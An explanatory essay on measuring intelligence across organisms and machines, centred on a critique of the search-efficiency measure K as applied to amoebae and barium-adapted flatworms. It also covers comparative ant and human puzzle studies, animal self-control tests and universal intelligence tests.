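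A theoretical paper on artificial agents, *General agents contain world models* (2025), keeps the size of goals separate from competence. It describes an agent by the maximum depth of its goals, which reflects how many subgoals they combine, and by a failure rate, δ. For goals up to that depth:

agent's chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible agent's chance

If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, this agent succeeds at least 60% of the time. The clock controller could have a very low failure rate, but its goals would be shallow, because depth does not depend on kilometres. This is also a fairer way to judge Maria's campaign, because she could be close to the best possible campaigner even if her chance of ending malaria was tiny. The two numbers don't measure how many different means an agent can use, so they would not replace a test of flexibility.

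### More dimensions than space and time

Pezzulo and Levin regard the two-axis drawing as a useful simplification of a cone with many dimensions, including the complexity of a system's goals, the variety of means it can use and the range of others it cares about. A system can do well on some dimensions and badly on others. Their example is a honeybee, which may navigate over a fairly large area but have a cone that extends only a short way in time. The clock controller's cone would similarly extend very far in space, but the controller would have very little variety of means.

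This reply accommodates the controller, but it makes the cone harder to use as a measure. Pezzulo and Levin also claim that, as a first approximation, systems with more extended cones are better at solving difficult problems flexibly. That claim is partly true by definition if variety of means counts towards a cone's extent, and the controller is an exception to it if variety doesn't count.

A cone with many dimensions also has no single size until someone decides how much each dimension counts. We can rank a human above a bacterium without making that decision, because the human's cone is larger in every dimension that Pezzulo and Levin list. But the controller covers more space than the bee, and the bee has more ways of reaching its goals, so their ranking depends on how much weight an investigator gives each dimension.

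## Can intelligence be measured as search effort saved?

The cognitive light cone does not measure how skilfully a system pursues its goals, so a simple clock controller can have a larger cone than a dog. Another proposal measures how much effort a system saves in reaching a goal, compared with a blind search, whatever the goal's size. To apply this measure to cells as well as dogs, its supporters first had to broaden the idea of what a system can search.

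### Moving through gene activity and anatomy

Fields and Levin (2022), in *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition*, treat cognition as the competent navigation of any space. By a *space* they mean a set of states with a measure of the distance between them, such as the floor of a maze or all the patterns of gene activity a cell could have. If a cell had only two genes, we could plot its state as a point on a graph, with the activity of the first gene on the horizontal axis and that of the second on the vertical axis. If the first gene became more active, the point would move to the right. We can't draw the space for thousands of genes, but we can still calculate the distance between two states.

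Fields and Levin describe anatomy in the same way. A flatworm that regrows its head moves through the space of possible body shapes until it reaches the complete body. They also describe an implanted insulin pump as a simple robot that navigates a space of physiological states.

This vocabulary lets researchers ask the same question about a rat in a maze and a cell under chemical stress. However, anything that changes moves through some space. A cup of coffee cooling to room temperature moves steadily through the space of temperatures. To say that a cell navigates well, researchers need a standard by which the cell is more competent than the coffee.

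### The five parts of a problem space

Chis-Ciure and Levin offer such a standard. They adapt a framework that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed in the 1970s for human and artificial problem-solving, in which a solver searches through possible states for one that solves the problem. In the adapted version, a *problem space* has five parts, which the table lists for an amoeba following a chemical signal and a flatworm regrowing its head.

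| Part | Meaning | Amoeba | Flatworm |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | Situations the system can be in | About 500 patches of its membrane | Distribution of cell types and voltages |
| Operators | Moves between states, each with a cost | Pushing out part of the cell | Cell division, migration and specialisation |
| Constraints | Moves that are impossible | Those that would tear the membrane | Those that break the rules of head–tail layout |
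| Evaluation | How good each state is for the system | Energy spent on movement | Difference from the target shape |
| Horizon | How many steps ahead the system looks | 1 step of 0.3 seconds | About 22,000 steps of 1 second |

The entries for the horizon are the least convincing. Chis-Ciure and Levin base the amoeba's horizon on the time a chemical needs to diffuse across the cell, and the flatworm's on the roughly six hours its stem cells take to prepare to divide. They interpret the difference as a large increase in predictive depth. But a process can be slow without predicting anything, as when a pan of water takes ten minutes to boil.

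The measure itself is search efficiency, or K:

K = log₁₀(average cost of a blind search ÷ average cost of the system's own search)

The blind searcher chooses at random among the moves open to the system, and every move takes it the same effort. A system that does no better than this has a K of 0. Each additional point means that the system needs a tenth as much effort, so a system with a K of 3 needs a thousandth of the blind searcher's effort. A system that does worse than chance has a negative K.

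The cost could in principle be measured in joules or in molecules of cellular fuel, but both published calculations use time. They also make little use of the five parts. For example, the calculation of the amoeba's K does not use its 500 patches of membrane or its one-step horizon, because the calculation concerns the cell's position in a dish.

### When K adds up

Chis-Ciure and Levin see an advantage in K adding across independent stages of a search, because a biologist could then work out how much each mechanism contributes. Suppose a lock has two dials, each with 100 numbers, and opens only when both are right. A thief who tries combinations at random, without remembering earlier attempts, needs 10,000 attempts on average. A clue that narrows the first dial to ten numbers cuts this to 1,000, which is a K of 1. A similar clue about the second dial also gives a K of 1 by itself. With both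 clues the thief needs 100 attempts on average, so K is 2, the sum of the two.

Now suppose the two dials are on separate safes, which the thief opens one after the other. Each safe takes 100 attempts blindly and ten with the clues, so the totals are 200 and 20. K is 1 for each safe and still 1 for the whole job, because 200 ÷ 20 is only 10.

K therefore adds when the savings multiply, as they do when several things have to be right at once. One stage following another is not enough. Chis-Ciure and Levin include the condition that savings multiply in their derivation, but an organism that finds food, then eats it, then looks for shelter is more like the thief with two safes.

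### How much effort does an amoeba save?

The first worked example is *Dictyostelium discoideum*, a soil amoeba that crawls by pushing out temporary bulges called pseudopods. It has to travel 100 micrometres, about ten times its own length, up a gradient of the signalling chemical cyclic AMP.

For the blind search, they use the fact that a random walker takes four times as long to get twice as far:

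blind time ≈ distance² ÷ random motility

The measured random motility of individual cells is 30 to 40 square micrometres per minute. At that rate, the blind search takes 15,000 to 20,000 seconds, with a midpoint of 17,500, or nearly five hours. Chis-Ciure and Levin give a time of about 100 seconds for an amoeba that follows the gradient. The blind search takes about 175 times as long at the midpoint, so K is about 2.2.

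An amoeba that covered 100 micrometres in 100 seconds would be crawling at 60 micrometres a minute. This is hard to reconcile with measurements earlier in the same paper, which show pseudopods of about 3 micrometres emerging roughly every 15 seconds. Even if each pseudopod moved the whole cell forward by its full length in the right direction, the cell would travel only 12 micrometres a minute. It would need at least 500 seconds to cover the distance, which lowers K to about 1.5. The amoeba would still beat the random walker, but by a factor of 35 rather than 175.

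The blind time is open to question as well. The formula gives roughly the time that a wandering cell takes to get 100 micrometres from its starting point in any direction. Most of those directions lead away from the target, and a cell that misses a small target may wander far across the dish before it comes back. If the target is a circle of radius a in the middle of a round dish of radius R, and the cell starts at a distance r from the centre, diffusion theory gives the average time as:

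blind time = (R² ÷ 2D) × ln(r ÷ a) − (r² − a²) ÷ 4D

Here D is the random motility. The table uses 35 square micrometres per minute for D and a target 20 micrometres across. Its first row halves the blind time by using a version of the simple formula that Chis-Ciure and Levin also consider.

| Blind search | Average time | K if the amoeba takes 100 s | K if it takes 500 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the published estimate | 8,750 s | 1.9 | 1.2 |
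| Published estimate | 17,500 s | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Small target, 2-millimetre dish | 23 days | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Small target, 2-centimetre dish | 6 years | 6.3 | 5.6 |

The amoeba behaves the same way in both dishes, but its K is 2 points higher in the wider one because the blind cell has a hundred times more area to search. K depends far more on what the blind cell has to find, and where it can move, than on measurement error. Chis-Ciure and Levin call their result robust because the uncertainty in random motility changes K by less than 0.13, but this shows only that the result is robust to measurement error.

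### Flatworms that adapt to barium

In the second case, an experiment published in 2019, Emmons-Bell, Durant and others kept planarian flatworms in water containing barium chloride. Barium blocks potassium channels, which cells need to control their voltage. According to Chis-Ciure and Levin, about 83% of the worms lost their heads within 72 hours. A bud of new tissue appeared after about 15 days, and by day 37 the worms had normal-looking heads that tolerated barium. After 30 days in fresh water, they had lost this tolerance, and barium destroyed their new heads within a day. A permanent genetic change would not have disappeared so easily.

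The researchers compared gene activity in adapted and ordinary heads. *Regenerative adaptation to electrochemical perturbation in planaria*, the public record of the data, describes three samples per condition, each pooled from 25 worms. About 2,700 of 138,026 gene sequences, or 1.98%, differed in activity. Several of these affect the movement of ions, including one for a channel called TRPMα, which the adapted heads had begun to produce. Drugs that inhibit channels of this type removed the tolerance, so these channels seem to be part of how the worms adapted.

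Fields and Levin find this impressive because planarians do not meet barium in the wild, so they were under no selection pressure to adapt to it. Bacteria can cope with a new poison when a few random variants survive and multiply, but planarian cells do not divide quickly enough for that. The worms also had no time to try every possible pattern of gene activity, many of which would have killed the cells.

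Chis-Ciure and Levin try to calculate how long a blind search would have taken. They suppose that the worm had to change exactly ten genes out of the 2,700, which gives 5.6 × 10²⁷ possible sets. A decapitated worm has about 100,000 stem cells, and each tries one new set in every 30-hour division cycle. Going through all the sets takes 5.6 × 10²² cycles, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ years. The worms took 37 days, so:

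K = log₁₀(6 × 10²⁷ seconds ÷ 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 21

This is a saving of about a sextillion (10²¹), the same figure as in the paper's abstract. However, a later passage in the preprint puts the worm's reduction in futile exploration at "roughly ten-billion-fold". Ten billion is 10¹⁰, so that phrase implies a K of 10 and understates the calculated saving by a factor of about a hundred billion.

### Ten genes or two?

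Chis-Ciure and Levin assumed that ten genes had to change, which they considered cautious because 2,700 sequences had changed. The experiment did not establish that all ten were necessary. A gene can change as a side effect of the stress, or because the worm is building a head, without helping it survive barium. The table repeats their calculation with smaller numbers.

| Genes that must change | Possible sets | Time for blind search | K |
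|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.9 × 10²⁰ years | 21.3 |
| 5 | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 41 million years | 8.6 |
| 3 | 3.3 billion | 112 years | 3.0 |
| 2 | 3.6 million | 46 days | 0.1 |

If two genes are enough, the worm does hardly any better than chance. Levin has elsewhere described the adaptation as involving "just a handful of genes", but the estimate of search effort saved differs by 18 orders of magnitude depending on whether a handful means three or ten.

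Researchers could narrow this down by blocking the changes one at a time in worms that have already adapted, as the drug experiments did for TRPM channels. If blocking a change removed the tolerance, the worm needed that change. They would have to block some changes in pairs, because one gene may compensate for the loss of another.

The calculation also assumes that only one of the possible sets works. Suppose instead that each cell changes ten genes at random, but only two particular genes need to change and the other eight changes do no harm. About one set in 81,000 contains both. With 100,000 cells, at least one would probably find a working set within the first 30 hours.

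The fraction of sets that work therefore determines the blind time, but nobody knows that fraction. If one set in a billion works, K is about 2.5, however many genes each set contains. If one in a million works, K is −0.5, and the worm takes longer than a blind search would.

Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin (2026), in *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor*, examined whether individual worms reach different solutions by measuring gene activity separately in 12 worms that had regrown their heads in barium. Ten had similar patterns and the other two formed a possible second group, though the team warns that two worms are too few to be sure. The team concludes that the worms do not each find one of a large number of solutions. This result doesn't establish how many solutions exist, because worms that all search in the same way may arrive at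 the same solution and never reach thousands of others.

### Where the 2,700 genes came from

Chis-Ciure and Levin's estimate is as cautious as they say in two respects. First, their blind search chooses from only 2,700 sequences, a list taken from worms that had already solved the problem. Without that list, it would have to choose ten sequences from all 138,026, and K would be about 38. Second, their estimate doesn't count the choice of whether each gene goes up or down, which would add another 3 points.

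The list may also be much too long. Kapsetaki and colleagues point out that the 2019 experiment did not separate the effects of barium from those of regrowing a head. Their own experiment compared worms in barium with undisturbed worms in water and with worms that had regrown from tail pieces in water. Regrowth without barium changed the activity of 1,853 genes. Worms that had adapted to barium differed from the undisturbed ones in the activity of only 132 genes, and 42 of those had also changed in the worms regrown from tails.

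The same method gives a K of about 8 instead of 21 with ten genes out of 132, and about 6 with the 90 genes that had not changed in the regrown tails. If the worm needed to change only five of the 132, K would be 2.0, slightly below the published figure for the amoeba.

The two experiments are not directly comparable, though. Emmons-Bell and colleagues analysed heads, while Kapsetaki and colleagues analysed whole worms, in which the rest of the body could hide changes confined to the head. The latter also grouped the sequences into genes, which makes the count smaller. Oddly, worms rebuilding their heads in barium changed few of the genes that accompany ordinary regrowth. Kapsetaki and colleagues suggest that these worms either skipped unnecessary steps or had finished them before the measurement.

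The worms' time, on the other side of the ratio, is less of a problem. The 37 days include losing the old head and growing the new one, as well as any search for the right genes. The worms in the 2026 experiments had complete heads when the team collected them after 16 or 23 days, but using 16 days instead of 37 adds only 0.4 to K. However, the blind search includes no time for growing a head, which matters when the search is easy. A worm that found the right genes immediately would still spend weeks building its head, and could score below zero for that reason alone.

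K is also supposed to use the average effort of the system's search, which should include failures. Some of the worms in the 2026 experiments died in the barium without reaching the goal, so an average over only the successful worms overstates how good flatworms are at reaching it.

### Did the worms search at all?

The worms may have solved the problem by recognising it as a familiar one. Barium depolarises cells, as do other stresses that planarians could have met during their evolution. Fields and Levin suggest that the cells might treat all of these as one problem, a change in membrane voltage, and respond with one set of changes in gene activity. They see this as a simple form of generalisation.

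If they are right, the worm never had to choose among 10²⁷ possibilities. It might have had, say, 50 stored responses to different kinds of stress. A cell choosing blindly among those 50 would soon find the right one, and K would be close to zero or negative. Most of the searching would have happened earlier, as natural selection favoured worms with useful responses over millions of years. K does not count that earlier search, although without it the worm would have had no responses to choose from.

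Researchers could test this explanation by depolarising the worms' heads with a drug that doesn't act on potassium channels, waiting for the worms to adapt, and comparing the changes in gene activity with those that barium causes. If the changes were largely the same, the worms would probably be using a general response to depolarisation. If each drug caused a different set of changes, that would suggest that the worms find specific solutions to new problems, and would make a large search space more plausible.

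How someone describes a problem greatly affects how hard it is. *Physical Complexity of a Cognitive Artifact* (2025) illustrates this with the Soma cube, a puzzle whose seven pieces fit together to make a cube. The paper represents every arrangement of the pieces as a point in a network, with lines between arrangements that differ by adding or removing one piece. Most solvers who do not try everything explore only part of this network.

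This causes a difficulty for K, because Chis-Ciure and Levin regard reformulating a problem as a common mark of intelligence but also require the blind searcher to work in the same problem space as the system. Someone who starts a jigsaw by picking out the straight-edged pieces has made the search much smaller. If the blind searcher also begins with those pieces in a separate pile, K does not count the cleverest thing the person did. If it begins with all the pieces in the box, it and the person are no longer searching the same space.

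### What K would a rolling marble get?

A good measure of intelligence should give a marble rolling down a slope a very low score. Suppose the slope is one metre long, the marble starts against a wall at the top, and each centimetre counts as one move. A blind walker that goes up or down at random takes an average of 100², or 10,000, moves to reach the bottom. The marble takes 100, so its K is 2, about the same as the published figure for the amoeba. If each millimetre counts as a move, the blind walker needs a million moves and the marble a thousand, and K rises to 3.

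Chis-Ciure and Levin could reply that gravity stops the marble from rolling uphill. The blind walker is subject to the same constraints, so it can't go uphill either, and both take 100 moves. K is then zero, as it should be. But a sceptic can apply the same argument to the amoeba. The chemistry of its receptors and internal skeleton makes it far more likely to push out a pseudopod towards the signal than away from it. If that chemistry counts as a constraint, the amoeba's K also falls to zero.

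One reasonable way to tell these cases apart is to check whether a system's ability to move is separate from its way of choosing a direction. Damaging an amoeba's receptors can leave it able to crawl but without any preferred direction, so the two are separate, and K can measure what the way of choosing contributes. Nothing inside a marble chooses its direction, so no damage or repair would make it wander about the slope at random.

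Another way is to put an obstacle in the path. Chis-Ciure and Levin define intelligence as the ability to search effectively despite unforeseen obstacles, but their formula for K does not require any. If a ruler lies across part of the slope, the marble may roll into it and stay there, just as James's iron filings stayed pressed against the card. Its search effort would then be infinite and its K negative infinity, while the blind walker would eventually get round the end of the ruler. Averaging K over many arrangements of obstacles would fit the definition much better than measuring it on a single clear run.

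Neither published case includes such a test for the amoeba. Barium is a real obstacle for the flatworm, which is one reason the experiment is interesting whatever its K turns out to be. Chis-Ciure and Levin plan to extend the theory by treating the best search as the steepest descent through a landscape whose height is a measure of prediction error. This may make the marble harder to exclude, because the amoeba and the marble would then both be going downhill, differing only in the kind of landscape.

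### Does 21 beat 2?

The published figures, taken at face value, place the flatworm 19 points above the amoeba. Chis-Ciure and Levin say that K controls for the difficulty of the task, because the effort of a blind search and the system's own effort both grow with the size of the problem. That would work if the two grew at the same rate, but they often grow at different rates.

Suppose a child opens a door by copying a four-digit code from a slip of paper. There are 10,000 possible codes, so a blind search takes 10,000 attempts on average, and the child takes one. Her K is 4. With a 22-digit code, her K is 22, which is higher than the flatworm's, although copying the code takes her only a few seconds longer and a little more care. K rises by 18 because a blind search now takes 10¹⁸ times as many attempts.

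The opposite can happen with an easy problem. If an amoeba cannot crawl faster than 12 micrometres a minute, then with the published blind time, no amoeba of its kind can score more than about 1.5 on the 100-micrometre journey. A more intelligent amoeba would score no higher than one that went straight to the target. The flatworm's 21 and the amoeba's 2 therefore mostly reflect the sizes of the two problems, and do not show that a worm is more intelligent than an amoeba.

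Another reason to tie K to particular problems is that, averaged over all possible problems, no search method does better than blind search. This follows from the "no free lunch" theorems, which Dembski and Marks (2010) drew on in *The Search for a Search*, an earlier paper that measured the advantage of an assisted search over a blind one. An amoeba, for example, can find the source of a chemical signal because the concentration rises steadily towards it. If the concentrations were scattered at random across the dish, following them would not help.

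Dembski's affiliation on the paper is the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design, but the theorems do not support doubts about evolution. Real environments are not a random sample of all possible problems. They contain regularities, such as smooth gradients, and natural selection can favour organisms that exploit them. The theorems do imply that a high K shows a good match between a method and a problem, rather than a general ability to solve problems.

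### The case for an explicit baseline

Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that K is only as good as the blind search used for comparison. They give the example of a small brain circuit with 10,000 neurons and a million connections. A random search could vary the strengths of the connections, the firing rates of the neurons or the exact timing of every spike, and each choice would change K by many points. They see this as an argument for the measure, because anyone who calculates K has to state such choices openly and others can see what difference they make.

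This defence is fair. Critics can use the published figures to calculate exactly how much K depends on the number of genes, which they couldn't do with a vague claim that a flatworm "solves problems". But an assumption can be stated openly and still be wrong. For the flatworm, defensible choices produce values of K from below zero to 38, and the single published figure of 21 doesn't show this spread. Reporting K as a range, along with the assumption that changes it most, would be more informative.

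There is also a limit to what the baseline can add. Suppose one amoeba reaches the target in 500 seconds and another reaches the same target in 1,000. Whatever the blind search costs, it is the same for both, so it cancels when we subtract:

K₁ − K₂ = log₁₀(second amoeba's time ÷ first amoeba's time) = log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3

When systems face the same problem, an experimenter can learn as much by timing them as by measuring the search effort they save. The blind search affects the comparison only when the problems differ, which is also when it is hardest to agree on how much effort a blind search would take.

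### Comparing with the best possible search

Researchers have measured the efficiency of AI systems against other baselines. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (2025) divides the smallest number of steps that could solve a problem by the number the system actually took, and gives a score of zero if the system fails. A perfect solver always scores 1, so the child with the code scores 1 whether the code has four digits or 22, which seems right. The marble also scores 1 on a clear slope, so tests that use this baseline still need obstacles. They also require knowing the shortest solution, which nobody knows for a flatworm adapting to barium.

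*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which tests AI systems in unfamiliar game-like environments, compares the number of actions a system needs to solve an environment on first encountering it with the number people need. This human baseline works only for tasks that people can do, so it can't be used for regrowing a head. Chis-Ciure and Levin chose chance as their baseline, partly to avoid making humans or other animals the standard.

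Using several baselines would show how much the choice of baseline matters. *Learning to Trace Seiberg Dualities* (2026) does this for programs that search for chains of steps linking equivalent physics theories. It compares them with an uninformed search that spreads out in every direction and with a search that uses some knowledge of physics. It also multiplies efficiency by success rate, so a program gets no credit for problems it fails to solve. A similar study of the flatworm might compare it with random changes in all its genes, and then with random choices among its known responses to stress. The second comparison would show whether the worm had done more than rely on responses it inherited.

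*A Matter of Time* (2026) proposes measuring improvement instead of performance. Its score for living systems divides the gain in competence by the experience, energy, development and time it took, and counts the gain only while the system remains viable. The paper recommends reporting each of these amounts as well as the total, so that readers can check whether a conclusion depends on how they were weighted. A marble would score zero, because it rolls no better on the hundredth run than on the first. The flatworm's score is less obvious. It lost its tolerance to barium after a month in fresh water, but researchers could put it back in barium and time the growth of its third head. If that head grew faster than the second, the worm would have retained something from its first exposure.

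It should be possible to measure the amoeba's blind search instead of assuming it. An experimenter could put some cells in a dish with a cyclic AMP gradient and others in an identical dish with the same average amount spread evenly, then time how long each group takes to reach a marked spot. The second group would crawl with the same machinery and use similar energy, but would have no gradient to follow. The ratio of the two times would give a K for that dish without any formula for random walks. Small dishes would be best, because the second group would need about three weeks even in a dish two millimetres wide.

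## Do shared tests or several dimensions compare minds better?

When two systems face the same problem, an experimenter can compare their results directly, without estimating how long a blind search would take. But it is hard to find a problem that both can attempt. For example, nobody can give a single neuron and a whole brain the same puzzle. *The 2025 motile active matter roadmap*, a survey of research on things that move under their own power, therefore recommends looking for puzzles that suit both individuals and groups and are natural and pressing for both. An earlier version, *The 2024 Motile Active Matter Roadmap*, suggests scoring collective cognition by the hardest puzzle that a group of each size can solve. Other researchers place systems along several dimensions at once instead of looking for a shared puzzle.

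### Ants and people in the same maze

In *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans* (2025), Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues gave ants and humans the same puzzle, based on moving a piano through a house. The solver has to get a large T-shaped load through three chambers connected by two narrow slits. The load fits through only after a series of turns, and most of the obvious moves are wrong. According to the Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024), ants and people are the only creatures that consistently cooperate to carry loads much larger than themselves.

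The team built the maze in different sizes with the same proportions. The ants, longhorn crazy ants about 3 millimetres long, mistook the load for food and tried to get it to their nest beyond the last slit. The people pulled on handles fitted with force meters. Some groups could talk freely, while others were not allowed to speak or gesture and wore surgical masks and sunglasses, so they could communicate only by pulling on the load, as the ants mostly did.

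The researchers measured how many trials succeeded within a given number of attempts or a given path length. The table uses approximate figures from Giancotti's *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People*.

| Solver | Number in group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1 | Very few ever succeeded |
| Ants | About 7 | About half eventually succeeded |
| Ants | About 80 | All eventually succeeded |
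| Person | 1 | About 60% succeeded in under 13 attempts |
| People, no talking | 6–9 or 26 | About 17% succeeded in under 13 attempts |
| People, talking | 6–9 or 26 | About 75% succeeded in under 13 attempts |

The ants' figures count eventual success, so they are not comparable with the people's. On the team's measures, people did better than ants on average, and only the best ant results overlapped with the worst human ones. Ofer Feinerman, who led the research, said in Nautilus' *The Collective Power of Ants* that one person solves the puzzle more easily than a large group of ants. Group size had strikingly different effects on the two species, helping ants a great deal but making silent groups of people do worse.

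Dreyer and colleagues explain the ants' improvement with a simulation that closely reproduced their performance. A simulated ant that takes hold of the load pulls towards the nest for about ten seconds, then tends to pull in whichever direction the load is already moving. In a large group, no single ant can change the load's course much, so the load keeps going, slides along any wall it hits and often reaches the opening. With a small group, the load wanders and gets stuck in dead ends. The steady motion of a large group works as a short-term memory, although no individual ant remembers where the load has been.

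People who could not talk also followed the load once it moved. The first to pull in effect voted on its direction, and the others quickly complied. These groups tended to try the most obvious moves, which were usually wrong in this maze. The researchers suggest that people set aside their own opinions and went with what they expected the others to choose. But poor visibility could also explain the result, since someone standing beside a huge load can't see much of the maze. An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving everyone a view from above. If silent groups then did as well as individuals, poor visibility would have been the main problem.

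Talking removed the groups' disadvantage but gave them little beyond that. The Weizmann Institute laboratory's own summary, *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans*, reports that talking groups performed about as well as their average member and worse than their best one. They also spent tens of seconds talking before they moved anything, and Giancotti notes that they were considerably slower than the other solvers. They therefore rank first by number of attempts but last by time taken.

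Comparing group sizes within each species is more convincing than comparing the two species, because it is hard to make the maze equally suitable for both. A load that is 100 times longer, wider and taller weighs a million times as much, while a muscle enlarged in the same way is only about 10,000 times as strong. The team therefore put wheels on the human load, though the ants did not need them. The silent condition made communication similar for the two species, but the ants had more practice at working this way. Longhorn crazy ants regularly coordinate by pulling on food, whereas few people have ever moved furniture in silence with 25 others, so the silent version was a natural puzzle only for the ants by the roadmap's standard.

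### Thirty-six species and two tests

A less demanding shared task can cover many more species. MacLean, Hare and colleagues (2014), in *The evolution of self-control*, tested 567 animals from 36 species of mammals and birds on one or both of two tasks. In one, an animal found food under the same container three times in a row. The experimenter then hid food there again and, while the animal watched, moved it to another container. The animal passed if it searched the new container first. In the other, an animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder. The experimenter then substituted a transparent one, and for ten trials the animal had to go round to the end instead of bumping into the wall in front of the food.

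Species with larger brains generally did better. Among the 23 species that did both tasks, brain volume accounted for 60% of the variation in their average scores, while brain volume relative to body size accounted for only 3%. Primate species with more varied diets also tended to score higher, but those living in larger groups did not.

The scores on the two tasks had a correlation of 0.53, so a species' score on one task accounts for about 28% of the variation in scores on the other. The Asian elephant shows how much a result can depend on the choice of task. It had the largest brain in the sample and the lowest score on the container task. Brain volume accounts for 4% of the variation on that task with the elephant included and 55% without it. Elephants rely heavily on smell, so watching a hand move food may be a poor way for them to learn where it is. MacLean and colleagues advise extreme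 caution with species that did only one task.

Birds are another exception. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* found that these birds matched great apes despite having smaller brains. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* points out that MacLean and colleagues tested very few birds. It also raises the possibility that parrots' poor results reflect a flaw in the cylinder task rather than poor self-regulation, since parrots are among the best animals at turning down a small reward to get a larger one later.

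The two tasks may not measure self-control. An animal at the transparent cylinder only has to stop making a useless movement, not choose between a small reward now and a better one later. *The comparative science of "self-control"* praises the size of the 36-species study but for this reason denies that it gives insight into how self-control evolved. Dunbar and Shultz (2025), in *Self-control has a social role in primates*, reanalysed results from five tasks that another team had given to the same primate species as tests of inhibition. The tasks fell into two groups, with the container task and waiting for a delayed reward in one, and three tasks with barriers or cups in the other.

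MacLean and colleagues found that different populations of the same species got similar scores, with correlations of 0.95 for the cylinder task and 0.87 for the container task. These figures come from only five and six species, respectively, but they suggest that the tasks measure something consistently. A task can give consistent results without measuring what researchers intend. Loyant, Collins and Joly (2025), in *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*, reviewed 143 papers and concluded that the common tests often fall short in both respects.

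### Are bodies and senses part of cognition?

MacLean and colleagues tried to make their tasks fair by requiring every animal to pass the same preliminary trials. They reasoned that an animal that could find food in an opaque cylinder had the eyesight, interest and movements that the main test required, so any remaining difference would be cognitive.

Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, reject the idea behind such controls. They argue that cognition evolved as part of how animals sense and move, so researchers should not treat bodies and senses as a nuisance to remove when studying it. Their evidence includes the primate brain, where connections that carry visual information spread far beyond the areas usually called visual. Some areas that process vision at later stages also take part in attention, working memory and dealing with numbers.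 Barton and Barrett doubt that anyone can identify a boundary between seeing and thinking.

They also think that supposedly general tests favour human abilities. Researchers sometimes call crows "feathered apes", but they don't describe people by comparing them to crows. Biologists write about "higher" cognition, although they would find it odd to call one animal's way of walking higher than another's. People might not score highest on a test based on what crows or octopuses do best.

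The ants support part of this argument. Their group memory depends on how they grip a load, feel its motion and adjust their pull, so an experimenter who removed the effects of their bodies would remove the memory too. A shared maze can still show which whole system, body included, gets a load through the slits more efficiently, but it can't show by itself how much of a quantity called "cognition" each system has apart from its body. The objection is also weaker for people with disabilities, because what someone can think is often easy to separate from how they can express it.

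### A score over every possible environment

One way to avoid favouring the tasks of a particular species is to include every task. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined *universal intelligence* as an agent's performance across all the environments that a computer could simulate:

universal intelligence = Σ 2^(−L) × V

The symbol Σ means that we add up the result for every environment. V is the reward that the agent can expect to collect in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. L is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment. (Theorists usually write K instead of L, but this K has nothing to do with search efficiency.)

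Simple environments count for more than complex ones. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe gets a weight of 2⁻¹⁰, about a thousandth, and one that takes 20 bits gets about a millionth. An agent therefore gains little by mastering one elaborate environment if it fails in many simple ones. The weights also keep the total finite, although there are infinitely many environments. A simple environment can still be difficult, since a game with short rules can be very hard to play well.

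A program's length depends on the language it is written in, known technically as the *reference machine*. Suppose one language takes 5 bits to describe a maze and 10 bits to describe a game of copying melodies. An agent that is perfect at the maze and useless at melodies scores 2⁻⁵, or about 0.031, across these two environments. An agent with the opposite talents scores 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001. In a language that describes melodies in 5 bits and mazes in 10, the two scores are swapped.

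Legg and Hutter's supporters can reply that a program in one language will also run in another if someone adds a translator of fixed length. This limits how much an environment's weight can differ between languages, but the limit may not help much. With a translator 100 bits long, the weight could still differ by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly either. To be sure that a program is the shortest one for an environment, we would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those run for a very long time, and there is no general method for telling whether one will eventually produce an answer or run for ever. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) calls the measure a definition of intelligence, not a test. Using it as a test would require watching an agent for an infinite time in each of infinitely many environments.

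### Adapting one test to any subject

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo describe a more practical design for a *universal test* that an examiner could give to a person, an animal, a machine or a hybrid. It uses only environments that distinguish well between subjects. The test starts with very simple environments, then adjusts their difficulty and speed to how the subject is doing. The result depends on how complex and how fast an environment the subject can cope with, and it becomes more accurate the longer the test lasts.

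In an early trial, people and some standard learning programs did the same exercises through different interfaces. People did not clearly beat the programs, although people were far more capable in general. The prototype test did not adapt to the subject, used simple patterns, and involved no social behaviour. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo conclude that the test may well have been universal but did not measure intelligence properly. Ordinary IQ tests have a similar weakness when machines take them. In 2003, Dowe and Sanghi wrote a very small program that did fairly well on many of them.

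A universal test keeps the task the same and changes the *interface*, which is how the subject receives information, responds and gets rewards. The interface can greatly affect the score. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo give the example of Kate Allatt, whose doctors thought she was in a vegetative state until someone realised that she could spell out words by blinking. She would have scored zero on a test that required speech or writing.

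They propose that a fair interface should neither add information about the task nor hide any. Even this isn't enough to make two interfaces equally easy. Consider a game in which two players take turns to claim a number from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. This is noughts and crosses in disguise, because the numbers fit into a square grid in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15:

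| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

Every position in one game matches exactly one position in the other, so both versions contain the same information. Most people still find the number version much harder, because they can see a row of crosses at a glance but have to work out sums. A calculator program might find the numbers easier. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo recognise that converting between interfaces takes computing effort and that a definition of fairness needs to limit that effort. But the amount of effort depends on the subject's senses and habits, which is close to Barton and Barrett's point.

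Nobody knows in advance which interface suits an unfamiliar subject, so the examiner has to try several and use the best result. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo therefore define a more universal test as one that takes the subject's maximum score across many less universal tests. A low score may mean only that the examiner has not yet found the right interface.

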